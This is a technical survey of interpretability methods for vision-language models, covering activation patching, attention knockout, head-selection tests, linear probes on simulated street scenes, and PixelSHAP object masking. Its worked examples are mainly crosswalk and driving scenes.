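Copying the last token's activations left 90–98% of outputs unchanged. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that last-token patching fails in vision-language models because visual information is spread over many image tokens.

Patching every token reveals little about the chosen layers, because the rest of the model then receives the same input as in the yellow-banana run. It should start its answer as it would for a yellow banana, whichever layer the researchers patched. This also explains why none of the 900 patched samples flipped in the opposite direction, which the team presents as confirming that these layers have a one-way causal role. The flip rate was below 100% partly because some answers already gave the usual color. Among the samples where the model initially reported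 the visible color, 79–94% flipped.

In seven of the nine models, copying only the image tokens produced 97% to 101% as many flips as copying everything. (The 101% reflects one extra flip.) The share was 81% in InternVL2 and 70% in Qwen2-VL, where some of the color information may already have moved to the text tokens. So the layers after the chosen ones still depended heavily on the image tokens for the color. This doesn't rule out color information in the text tokens, because after a text-only patch the later layers could still read blue from the image tokens and overwrite what the patch had inserted.

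The choice of layer probably also explains why last-token patching failed, since patching the last token at the final layer would have to work. The team's examples for Qwen2-VL use layer 18. In the 7B version of the same model, Cui and colleagues found that patching the last token had no effect before layer 20. The tasks differ, but together the results suggest that at layer 18 the last token does not yet contain the information that determines the answer.

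A question swap at the last token can succeed at a layer where a picture swap fails. After a picture swap, hundreds of image tokens still contain the target's color, and later layers can copy it to the last token again. The image tokens can't restore the original question after a question swap, because they are the same in both runs. The other text tokens could, but the last token may already have received the relevant information from them by the middle layers.

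*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies a question swap to similar pictures, such as one of a blue strawberry. The picture stays the same, but one prompt leads the model to report the visible color and the other leads it to report the usual color. The experiment patches activations between the two prompts in both directions, only at the last token. This can reveal how the model selects between the two colors, while the banana experiment traces where the visible color comes from.

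Last-token patching can work even when the image tokens differ. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with the image first and prompts with the question first. Copying the last token's hidden state from the image-first run into the question-first run recovered many correct answers, but only in a narrow band of middle layers. A test at one layer could easily have missed that band.

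Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also found that the layer where a decision becomes visible can be a poor layer for changing it. They took the average difference between hidden states for altered and normal pictures and added it to every token in InternVL2. At layer 3, this raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.4 percentage points, to 87.0%. Near the layer where the visible color overtakes the usual one, the gain was at most 0.3 points.

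### Which part of the image to copy

Cui and colleagues found that copying only the tokens that cover an object, such as a pedestrian or a signal in a street scene, can fail as a test even when the answer depends on that object. They used two pictures of a red and a blue square. The target picture had the red square on the left, and the source picture had it on the right. They replaced the tokens of each square in the target picture with those of the same-colored square in the source picture. Each position in the target picture therefore kept its color but received tokens from the opposite side. If these tokens determined the order of the squares, a model that had correctly chosen the red square on the left should now choose the blue one on the right.

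Copying only the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer. When the researchers also copied the strip of background around each square, the answer switched, both when they replaced the vectors entering the language model and when they patched its hidden states up to layer 24. The vision encoder had spread information about the order of the objects into the background. Part of the difference could come from the size of the intervention, since a strip contains many more tokens than a square. However, simple position classifiers trained only on object tokens also detected the order in background tokens, which is independent evidence that the information had spread there.

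The team then removed the order information from the vectors entering the language model. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from a picture of the same square alone in the middle, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. Swapping only the squares' activations now changed the answer, at layers 11 to 20. The language model had apparently built its own representation of the order, which has little effect on the answer when the encoder supplies a stronger one. A swap that changes nothing can therefore mean that the model has a second source for the same information.

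Cui and colleagues tested the role of the encoder's signal on ordinary photographs by strengthening it in all image tokens. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's wrong answers about spatial relations and 40.2% of Gemma 3 4B's. Adding random directions instead corrected 13.1% and 9.6%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each question, which favors the method, but they report that the gains persisted when they chose it on separate data.

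For the crosswalk, a researcher could first copy the signal's tokens between the edited photographs and then widen the area step by step. At each size, copying an equally large area elsewhere in the picture would serve as a control. If only the widest area changed the answer, the model could still be using the signal, because the encoder may have spread information about it to the surrounding tokens, which an attention map limited to the signal would miss.

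### Changing a robot's instruction

Researchers have also applied question swaps to vision-language-action models, which control robots by turning camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks. They left the images unchanged and altered the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a broader term such as "fruit" for "apple", reversing a direction, naming an object absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction.

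They patched the module that generates movements, not the language model that reads the instruction. Their formula uses the error relative to the demonstrated movement as the score, so a negative effect means the original state brought the movement closer to the demonstration.

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to a missing instruction. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as a synonym did. The models may have inferred the task largely from the scene, which would be easy with only ten tasks. The equivalent test for a street model is to ask it to point to a bicycle in a scene without one. If it points to the pedestrian anyway, a correct answer to "Point to the pedestrian" is weak evidence that it used the word "pedestrian".

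Direction words had the strongest effect at layer 1 in π0.5 and at layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T. This could be because the two models feed language into the movement module differently, but Wulff and Cangelosi treat that as a hypothesis because the models differ in other ways too. Their measure compares every movement with the original demonstration, so it shows that the instruction affects the movement, but not that the model interprets the instruction correctly.

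The layer profiles come mostly from attribution patching, a cheaper approximation. Exact patching needs a new run for every layer and position. That is manageable for 28 layers and one token, but patching each of Molmo's 784 heads at each of the 1,152 image tokens of a large photograph would take 903,168 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the score is to small changes in each hidden state:

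E ≈ (source state − target state) · (gradient of M at the target state)

The estimate is accurate only if the score changes roughly in proportion to the change in the hidden state. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T but only 0.089 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimated effect was positive, but exact patching found a negative one. A researcher could use attribution patching to shortlist heads and tokens in Molmo, but only after checking a sample of the estimates against exact patching in the same model.

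## Blocking attention to find the layers an answer needs

Attention knockout cuts a connection within a single run, whereas activation patching copies information from one run into another. For example, a knockout can stop the question's tokens from attending to the image in layers 12 to 17. If the right answer then becomes less likely, the model could not fully compensate for losing that connection. Geva and colleagues used the method in 2023 to study how text-only language models recall facts, and other researchers have since adapted it to images.

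### Cutting a connection

Knockout works in the same way as the causal mask. The researcher adds a second matrix B to the attention scores:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M + B) V, where B is −∞ for every blocked pair of tokens and 0 for all others.

Subtracting a large finite number also works. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) subtracts 10,000 from each blocked score, which makes its weight effectively zero.

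In the three-token example from the attention formula, "safe" had scores of 2 for the signal, 0 for the road surface and 1 for itself. Blocking the signal leaves the scores 0 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.27 for the road surface and 0.73 for "safe". The head's output changes from (7.1, 1.4) to (1.5, 4.2), partly because the signal is lost and partly because the other two tokens receive more weight. Either effect of a knockout can harm the answer.

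The researcher measures the harm as a loss in probability:

L = P(right answer, nothing blocked) − P(right answer, connection blocked)

The effect of a block depends on which attention it removes. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) apply the block in every head but leave attention among text tokens intact. They also keep everything the model computed before the block began, so a token that has already taken in information about the signal can still pass it on. In the crosswalk example, blocking only the generated tokens can't affect a first word of "No", because the model predicts that word from the last position of the prompt.

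### Why researchers block several layers at once

Suppose that heads in layers 14, 15 and 16 can all carry information from the signal to the word "safe". If a researcher blocks only layer 15, "safe" still receives the information in layer 14 or 16. The losses might look like this (invented numbers):

| Blocked layers | Loss |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.01 |
| 14–16 | 0.35 |

If three neighboring layers can do the same job, blocking attention in one layer at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Researchers therefore often block a window of neighboring layers and move it through the model in overlapping steps. This is less precise, since a large drop in performance shows that the model needs something in the window but not which layer provides it. A window can also be too narrow. If layer 20 could do the same job as layers 14 to 16, blocking those three would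 reduce performance only slightly, even if the model normally relies on them.

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) point out that knockout measures the damage from cutting a path but doesn't establish that the model uses that path in a normal run. They also patch the activations of all image tokens or all text tokens. If both methods identify the same layers, the result is less likely to be a side effect of blocking attention.

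### Routes from the image to the answer

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the last position of the prompt in LLaVA 1.5 takes information directly from the tokens that cover an object. Blocking this connection did the most damage in the middle-to-late layers. They found little effect from blocking the image tokens' connections to the bottom row of the image, where earlier work had suggested that the model might collect a summary.

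Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that image information can reach the answer through the question tokens. When they prevented the generated tokens from attending to the image, the model still scored 0.4 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When they blocked the question tokens instead, the model failed completely, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the whole image. They conclude that the question tokens store a general description of the picture. The score of 0.4 supports this, because the generated tokens could get image information only from the question tokens. The complete failure is harder to interpret, because the generated tokens may need question tokens that have processed the image to direct their own attention, even if those question tokens store little of the picture.

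The information that question tokens take in can also help the model answer other questions. In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) put up to 16 questions about a photograph into one prompt and compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question asked alone. Their main test had 1,597 questions about 100 scenes. Across 22 models, asking the questions together corrected 15.4% to 29.8% of each model's errors but made 4.7% to 30.8% of its right answers wrong.

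In the 14 models that allow custom masks, Guo and colleagues then blocked the earlier questions from attending to the image but left their words visible to later questions. Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 percentage points overall, and 24.6% of the corrected answers became wrong again. The earlier questions had therefore passed information from the image to the later questions, in addition to their wording.

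To find the layers involved, the team repeated the attention block in overlapping windows, each covering about a sixth of the model's layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, the windows were layers 0–5, 3–8 and so on to 30–35, followed by a shorter one at the end. In 12 of the 14 models, the window where blocking did the most damage was centered between 30% and 64% of the way through the model. The models lost at most 5.0% of the corrected answers when the deepest layers were blocked.

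Blocking attention in each model's most damaging window of layers removed 13.8% to 33.8% of the corrected answers, but no more than 6.3% of the answers that had been right either way. The later question's attention to its target fell most in a range of layers that began 3 to 11 layers after that window. Guo and colleagues infer a two-step process in which visual information first passes into the earlier questions, and the later question then draws on them and attends to its target.

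The order of the steps is plausible, but the size of the gap between the two groups of answers is less certain. Each group had at most 80 questions per model, and picking the worst of 12 or 13 windows exaggerates the loss. The corrected answers were probably also more fragile, since the model had got those questions wrong when they were asked alone. Matching the two groups by the model's confidence would show how much this affects the gap.

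For a 28-layer model such as Molmo, which was not among the 14, the same proportions would correspond to roughly layers 8 to 18, though this range is only a reasonable starting point. The study also implies that each question in a crosswalk experiment needs its own prompt. If a prompt asks "What does the signal show?" before "Is it safe to cross the street?", blocking only the safety question's access to the image still lets image information reach it through the earlier question.

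### Twelve ways to choose heads

Kadir and Sonntag applied knockout to sets of heads that they had chosen by their attention maps. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They showed it strips of six pictures, asked about one of them, and ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to that picture. They varied three parts of this procedure:

- **Question:** either "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?" or a request that names an object, such as "Find the truck."
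- **Attention source:** the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the generated answer.
- **Pictures:** comic panels or photographs.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 rankings. The researchers kept the top 100 heads from each and counted the heads shared by any two rankings that differed in only one respect.

| What changed | Heads shared out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
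| Nothing (two random halves of the data) | – | 96–99 |
| Pictures | 84 | 78–91 |
| Question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so the rankings agree far more than expected by chance. Still, changing only the token positions from which the researchers read attention typically replaced half of the heads. The high overlap between random halves shows only that repeating the same procedure gives nearly the same list, since a slightly different procedure gives another list just as consistently.

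### Necessity and steerability

Kadir and Sonntag then ran two tests on all 12 sets. The necessity test used 400 multiple-choice questions about which object a photograph shows. They blocked the chosen heads from attending to any image token and measured the loss. They then subtracted the loss on an unrelated photograph, where the model could only guess, to remove effects that had nothing to do with the object.

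The steering test used four photographs in a two-by-two grid. The researchers added 10,000 to the chosen heads' attention scores for one photograph and subtracted 10,000 from their attention scores for the other three. The steering score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.

For comparison, they drew at least 20 random sets for each chosen set, with the same number of heads in each layer. Matching the layers is important because the middle layers may do most of the reading from the image. A chosen set concentrated there could beat heads drawn from the whole model simply because of its depth. The results for the photograph strips were:

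| Question | Attention source | Necessity | Steering | Steering, mean of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel position | last prompt token | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Panel position | answer tokens | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Panel position | question tokens | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| Named object | last prompt token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| Named object | answer tokens | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.084 |
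| Named object | question tokens | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

The random sets had average necessity scores within 0.004 of zero. Across both kinds of pictures, heads found from the question tokens scored 0.083 higher than heads found from the last prompt token. The two sets that combined a named object with the question tokens scored higher than all 250 of their random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. After correction for 12 comparisons, the p-value was 0.048, the lowest possible with 250 random sets.

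In a further experiment, blocking the most necessary set only at the tokens of the question and the answer options gave a score of 0.140, the same as blocking it everywhere. Blocking it only at the last prompt token gave 0.000. The attention source matters so much because the question tokens had already taken in what the model needed by the last token, so it makes sense that heads selected for their attention there were dispensable. Abhinandan and colleagues found the same pattern when they blocked the answering position from the image.

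The steering test didn't separate the chosen heads from random ones. For every chosen set, at least 14% of random sets did as well, after the usual add-one correction. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a score of 0.148 could look strong or weak depending on which random set it was compared with. This casts doubt on earlier validations in two other 2026 studies, on "gaze heads" and "visual retrieval heads", which each compared their chosen heads with a single random set.

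This result applies to very strong steering. Adding 10,000 to the scores for one photograph makes a head ignore everything else, including the text, so 100 heads with different functions all do the same thing. In a pilot, Kadir and Sonntag added only 3 to the scores for the target photograph and subtracted 3 from those for the others. Before the softmax normalizes the weights, this multiplies those on the target by about 20 and divides those on the others by about 20, which preserves more of the head's own pattern. The two sets of heads found from named objects and question tokens scored 0.869 and 0.789, compared with averages of −0.103 and 0.204 for random sets. One of two other sets also beat its random sets. Five random sets per comparison are too few to be conclusive, but weaker steering may well work on the chosen heads.

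Attention heads are necessary if the answer gets worse when a researcher blocks them, and steerable if redirecting them changes the answer. Heads can have either property without the other. A group of heads could usually carry information from the signal to the question and still be hard to steer, because other heads keep supplying the original information. Heads that the model hardly uses could also change the answer when a researcher forces them to attend to one spot.

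### What a high rank on an attention map means

The 100 heads that attended most to the image overall had a necessity score of −0.002, so the model could do without them, at least for naming objects. Ranking heads by attention to the relevant region worked better, but only when the attention was read from suitable tokens. Any claim to have found a model's "visual heads" should state which tokens the attention was read from, which question the model received and how the heads compared with many random sets.

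The answer also depends on the model. In Qwen3.5-9B, heads found from the last prompt token had a necessity score of 0.223, about the same as the scores of the other sets. In Qwen2-VL-7B, one of two last-token sets was weakly necessary, with a score of 0.024. A researcher working with Molmo would have to test several sources.

Most rows in the City College tables of high-scoring heads come from words in the question, which was the better source in Qwen3-VL-8B. The colon may be an exception, because if it is the one before the answer, it is probably the last prompt token. The tables also list heads individually, whereas heads were found to be necessary in groups. Even the top 20 heads in Kadir and Sonntag's best rankings scored 0.036 and 0.015. Random selections of 9 to 29 heads from those that were necessary as a group had no detectable effect.

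Blocking only head 22 in layer 10, the supposed "navigable terrain head", might change nothing even if it belongs to a group of heads that the answer depends on. A more informative test would block all 19 heads in the City College tables together and compare the loss with the loss from blocking random sets of 19 heads in the same layers.

A region-based version of the necessity test would suit street scenes particularly well. On 120 grids of four photographs, Kadir and Sonntag blocked the chosen heads from attending to the photograph with the answer, and then to one of the others. The two blocked areas were the same size, so the difference in effect reflected their content. Sets of heads found from question or answer tokens accounted for 25% to 53% of the largest possible effect, while sets found from the last token accounted for at most 1%. In a crosswalk photograph, the two areas could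 be the pedestrian signal and a shop sign of the same size.

### Testing what a driving planner relies on

In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a system that plans a vehicle's path. The system combines features from a vision-language model and a 3D geometry model into a grid of 17 by 30 cells for each of three cameras. A separate planner attends to these 1,530 cells and predicts the vehicle's movement over the next four seconds.

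The area along the recorded path contained 2.19% of the grid's cells but received 12.89% of the attention to the grid. To see whether the planner relied on this area, the researchers replaced its features with the average features from the same camera. Unlike knockout, this leaves the cells available but removes what distinguishes them from the rest of the view.

| Cells replaced | Average shift of the predicted path |
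|---|---|
| Along the recorded path | 0.414 m |
| Random cells, same number | 0.043 m |
| 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| Random 5% | 0.066 m |
| 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |

The first comparison is the stronger one because the researchers defined the area by the path, not by the attention. Replacing the cells in that area moved the predictions nearly ten times as far as replacing random cells. However, the test covered only 12 scenes, chosen to include different route commands and levels of difficulty, and it measured how far the predictions moved, not whether they became less safe. The researchers also changed all three layers of the planner at once, so the test doesn't show which layer used the information from that area.

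Eight learned queries, one for each half-second step, direct the planner's attention in place of a typed question. The queries also contain the route command. With a command to turn left, 36.9% of the attention went to the front-left camera and 23.6% to the front-right one. With a command to turn right, the shares were 15.1% and 32.8%. The planner's attention clearly depends on the task, but the planner learned from recorded trajectories to respond to a few fixed commands, so this is little evidence of how the word "safe" directs attention in Molmo. Zhang and colleagues' results do show that a region-based test of reliance is practical on traffic scenes.

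### Finding layers specific to a question

A layer whose removal from the route harms the answer to "Is it safe to cross the street?" may be needed for every question about the picture. To find layers specific to the safety question, a researcher can subtract the loss on a control question about the same image:

D(W) = L(safety question, W) − L(control question, W)

W is a window of layers in which the question and all later text tokens can't attend to the image. Each L is a difference between two runs, so D is a difference of differences. A window is specific to the safety question if D is clearly above zero across many scenes.

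In an invented example, a scene shows a raised hand on the signal and a blue bus. The right answer is "No" to both the safety question and the control question, "Is the bus red?" With no attention blocked, the model answers "No" with probability 0.90 for the safety question and 0.92 for the control.

| Blocked layers | P("No"), safety | Loss | P("No"), control | Loss | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
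| 0–5 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| 6–11 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 12–17 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 18–23 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 24–27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The double difference identifies layers 12 to 17. The loss on the safety question alone would identify layers 0 to 5 instead, but answering the bus question depends on those layers just as much.

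The model might use these layers only to read the signal, which the bus question doesn't require, and not to judge safety. A second control, "Does the signal show a raised hand?", can test this. If D falls to about zero with this control, the model uses the window to read the signal. If D stays high, the safety question needs something more from the image in those layers, such as the position of an approaching car.

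Yes/no questions create a problem when a model favors the cautious answer. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.85 on the safety question whenever it can't use the image. In the raised-hand scene, where "No" is correct, losing all visual information would lower the probability of the right answer only from 0.90 to 0.85. In an edited version with a walking figure and a clear road, the right answer is "Yes", and its probability might fall from 0.80 to 0.15. Testing only the first scene would make the image seem hardly to matter, even though losing it changes the answer in the second. The experiment should therefore include equal numbers of scenes where "Yes" and "No" are correct, for both the safety question and the control question.

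Probabilities near 1 also compress differences. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 and one from 0.60 to 0.50 are both losses of 0.10, although the first requires a much larger change in the model's scores. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the losses are 2.5 and 0.4. If D is large in probability but disappears in log-odds, the two questions may have started from different levels of confidence.

A researcher can also compute D for heads by blocking a chosen set of them for both questions, then compare it with the values for random sets from the same layers. This would directly test the City College claim that certain heads respond to the safety question. It makes sense to run the test on the ordinary Molmo first, because in the team's modified Molmo, D could also reflect differences in the image tokens.

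### The pruning claim

Abdulrahman and colleagues also claim that probing can identify layers that could be pruned (removed to make the model smaller and faster), but they give no results for this. Neither their attention maps nor a knockout test could show that a layer can be pruned, because both examine only part of what a layer does.

In the invented table, blocking the image in layers 24 to 27 does not hurt performance, but this doesn't show that the layers can be pruned. Pruning them would also remove their attention among text tokens and their feed-forward blocks, which may be turning the information gathered earlier into an answer. In Kadir and Sonntag's control experiments, blocking 200 random heads from attending to the image lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.006. Blocking the same heads from attending to the text lowered it by 0.718 on questions that the model could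 answer from text alone.

A double difference near zero also doesn't show that layers are safe to prune. Layers 0 to 5 have a D of −0.01, yet both questions depend heavily on them. Even layers with a small loss under complete removal can be unsafe to prune together, because each may compensate for the others, as in the example with layers 14 to 16.

To support the claim, the team would have to remove the proposed layers and measure accuracy on crossing scenes it hadn't used to select them. Removing the same number of randomly chosen layers for comparison would show whether probing had improved the choice, and testing the pruned model on other visual tasks would show what else it had lost. The test also needs scenes where it is safe to cross, because a pruned model that still answers "No" at every crossing could pass if all the scenes were dangerous.

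Knockout results could support a smaller saving in computation. If the text tokens don't need the image after layer 23, the model could keep the remaining layers but drop the image tokens from them. For the 1600 by 900 photograph, this would remove 1,152 image tokens from layers 24 to 27.

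## Traffic-scene evidence from trained probes and edited images

Researchers have also tested vision-language models on traffic scenes without using attention maps. Some train a small classifier on a layer's hidden states to find out whether the layer encodes a fact, such as the presence of a pedestrian. Others edit the image, for instance by removing the pedestrian, and measure how the output changes to test what it depends on.

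### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results along with a constant. Theodoridis and colleagues first standardize the hidden state, meaning that they subtract the average over the training images and divide by the standard deviation. If f is the standardized state, w the weights and b the constant, the probe's score is

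z = w · f + b

For a yes/no concept, a positive score means "yes". In an invented example with two numbers per hidden state, w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. A scene with a pedestrian has the state (1.2, 0.4) and scores 2.5, and a scene without one has the state (−0.9, 0.6) and scores −1.9, so the probe classifies both correctly.

Real hidden states are much longer. Some of the team's probes read 4,096 numbers but had only 800 training images for a yes/no concept. With so many weights, a probe could separate the training images even if their labels were random, so only its accuracy on new images matters. The team tested its probes on scenes from a virtual town that it hadn't used for training.

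High accuracy on new images shows that a weighted sum of the numbers at that layer can recover the fact. It doesn't show that the model uses the fact, because the weights come from training the probe, and later layers may not use that combination of numbers. A probe could predict the pedestrian signal perfectly from the hidden states of a model that answers "No" to every question about crossing. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the fact is absent, since the layer may encode it in a more complicated form.

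### Simulated streets that differ in one detail

Theodoridis and colleagues used CARLA, an open driving simulator, to make sets of images that are identical except for one concept:

- **Presence:** whether there is a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel, ahead.
- **Count:** how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four.
- **Spatial relation:** which of a truck's two blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is walking on.
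- **Orientation:** whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is moving left or right.

The object appears 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 meters from the camera, except in the set for the side of the road, which starts at 10 meters. For each distance and each possible answer, the team made 500 images and used 400 for training, 50 for choosing the learning rate and 50 for testing.

The five models all have fewer than 4 billion parameters, because computers in vehicles can't run much larger ones. Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL are general models, VST had extra training in spatial reasoning, and DriveFusionQA had extra training on driving. The team tested VST before and after reinforcement learning, making six versions in total. The team trained probes on every layer of the vision encoder and the language model, and on the projector's output.

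Storing the hidden state of every token would have taken too much space, so the team averaged the states over all image tokens. In the language model, it also used the state of the last prompt token. Averaging discards the layout of the picture, so a truck with its left blinker on gives nearly the same average as one with its right blinker on, unless the tokens themselves contain information about the side. For spatial relations and orientation, the team also trained probes on separate averages for the left and right parts of the picture. If only these region probes succeed, the fact is implicit in the layout, and no single token needs to contain it.

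### Presence is easy to read, orientation is not

The table gives the range of accuracy across the six model versions at the shortest distance. The encoder probes read the last encoder layer. The language model probes read only the last token's hidden state after the last layer, which the model uses to pick its answer. Guessing would give 20% for counts and 50% for everything else.

| Concept | Probe, encoder | Probe, language model | Model's own answer |
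|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 93–100% | 95–100% | 87–100% |
| Barrel present | 94–99% | 100% | 82–100% |
| Number of pedestrians | 61–74% | 82–89% | 76–87% |
| Number of barrels | 74–95% | 96–98% | 74–91% |
| Truck's blinker | 53–58% | 89–100% | 50–100% |
| Pedestrian's side of the road | 63–74% | 98–100% | 63–100% |
| Pedestrian's direction | 56–71% | 61–67% | 45–53% |
| Bicycle's direction | 70–86% | 75–87% | 38–50% |

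The team corrected the layer-by-layer accuracies for chance with (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. An accuracy of 75% on a two-way question becomes 50%, as does 60% on a count, where guessing is right 20% of the time.

Probes for presence performed at chance in the first encoder layers and were nearly perfect by the middle-to-late layers at distances up to 20 meters. Probes for counts improved again inside the language model. In Ovis2.5 at 10 meters, corrected accuracy for the number of pedestrians rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16. These layers are about halfway through the language model, within the range of depths where Guo and colleagues found that blocking attention to the image hurt performance most.

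The blinker is the clearest example of how the language model can make a fact explicit. Probes on the whole-picture average scored close to zero (after correction) throughout the encoder, then rose from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. At 5 meters, however, region probes reached about 85% in Ovis2.5's encoder and 73% in Qwen3-VL's, so the layout of the encoder's output already contained the answer in these two models.

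No such jump occurred for orientation. At short distances, the encoders of Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL retained enough layout for region probes to read a bicycle's direction well, but the language model did not make that direction much more explicit. A pedestrian's direction was hard to read at every layer of every model. The extra training of VST and DriveFusionQA didn't noticeably change these patterns. At a crossing, a model might therefore detect a cyclist reliably but be unable to report which way the cyclist is going.

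Probe accuracy can dip even when the information is still present. In Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, accuracy for counts fell slightly at the projector and recovered in the language model. All the visual information in these two models passes through the projector, so the count must have survived there in a form that the probe couldn't decode.

### Distance

A pedestrian's presence was harder to read at 30 to 50 meters, and a barrel's was harder still. At 30 meters, the pedestrian measures 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image, and the barrel 34 by 43. In Molmo, a high-resolution token would cover a 53 by 53 pixel square of such an image, so the pedestrian would take up the area of about one and a half tokens and the barrel about half of one.

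The gap between near and far objects arose in the vision encoder, and the language model partly closed it. In Ovis2.5, corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 meters rose by 32% between the first and last language model layers. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the question helps by specifying which visual information is relevant. If the image comes before the question, the causal mask lets this help reach only the last token.

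At 20 meters or more, the encoder did not retain enough information to tell which blinker was on. A truck at 50 km/h covers 20 meters in about 1.4 seconds, so a model with this limit would detect a turn too late to warn a pedestrian.

The distance results come entirely from simulated images, which have simpler textures and less varied objects than photographs. The team tested probes on photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset, but only for pedestrians about 5 meters away. Without retraining, the probes detected a pedestrian in 81.5% to 97.6% of 168 cases and counted correctly in 61.5% to 90.4% of 52 cases.

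### Two failures that can share a heatmap

In Theodoridis and colleagues' terms, the failure to identify a pedestrian's direction is mostly perceptual, because both the probes and the answers were close to chance. InternVL3.5's failure on the blinker is clearly cognitive, because the probe was right 99.9% of the time but the model's answers were right only 50% of the time.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A better encoder might fix a perceptual failure but would do little for InternVL3.5's blinker errors. In VST, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of blinker answers from 58% to 81%, while the probe's accuracy rose only from 98.1% to 99.7%. The extra training apparently improved how the model used a fact it already encoded.

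The prompt also affects how often cognitive failure occurs. The main prompt listed the possible answers. When the team left out the list and compared the probabilities of the candidate answers, Ovis2.5 fell from 100% to 50% on the blinker question, and Qwen3-VL fell just as far on the question about which side of the road the pedestrian was on.

One possible cause is that a model spreads its probability over many words with similar meanings, so the expected word scores lower than another. To test this, the team trained a classifier on the scores of all vocabulary tokens and limited it to a few of them. In many cases, the classifier closed most of the gap by also counting tokens such as "none" as a "no". It could not do this for InternVL3.5's blinker errors, which remain unexplained.

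The team also tested whether the probes' weights affect the models' output. While each model described the picture, the team added the weights to its hidden states in the direction of the opposite fact. In every model, the pedestrian disappeared from at least 94% of the descriptions that had mentioned one. In InternVL3.5, the description switched to the other blinker in 26 of 31 usable cases, even though this model answers the direct question about the blinker no better than chance.

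This suggests that the fact can influence the model's text even when the one-word answer doesn't reflect it. However, the team tried five strengths for each picture, counted a success if any of them worked, and reported no comparison with random directions. The experiment shows that the models can be steered along these directions, but not that the directions are necessary for answering.

The two failures could look the same on an attention map. In InternVL3.5, information about the correct side reaches the last token, so some heads probably attend to the lit blinker even when the answer is wrong. A head could attend just as strongly to a pedestrian whose direction the hidden states don't encode, because the models detect the pedestrian's presence so well. Both maps would have a bright spot on the relevant object. A perceptual failure on a distant object might leave that area of the map dark,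 but a dark area isn't conclusive, since the encoder may have spread the information to neighboring tokens. Theodoridis and colleagues did not make attention maps, so these are predictions that someone could test on their images.

### Hiding objects from a model that answers questions

PixelSHAP, presented in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025), tests how the objects in a picture affect a model's answer. Detection and segmentation programs first find the objects. PixelSHAP then hides different combinations of them, asks the same question each time and measures how similar each answer is to the original. Goldshmidt designed it to work without access to the model's internals, so it can be applied to commercial models such as GPT-4o.

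Let v(S) be this similarity when only the objects in the set S are visible. The importance of object i is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other objects, |S| is the number of objects in S, and n is the total number of objects. If the objects become visible one by one, the formula gives the average amount that object i adds across all possible orders.

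Suppose a scene contains a red signal and an approaching car, and either is enough for the model to answer "No". The similarity is 0.5 with both hidden and 1.0 in every other case. Hiding either one alone doesn't change the similarity, so testing one object at a time would make both seem unimportant. The Shapley value of each is the average of 0.5 (when it appears first) and 0 (when it appears second), which is 0.25.

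Ten objects have 1,024 combinations, so PixelSHAP tests only a sample of them. It first hides each object separately, then adds random combinations. The result depends on how well the sample covers cases like the signal and the car.

The way PixelSHAP hides an object also affects the result. Covering the object's exact outline leaves a silhouette that the model may recognize, while covering a whole rectangle can hide parts of neighboring objects. Goldshmidt addresses this by covering the rectangle but leaving any other objects inside it visible.

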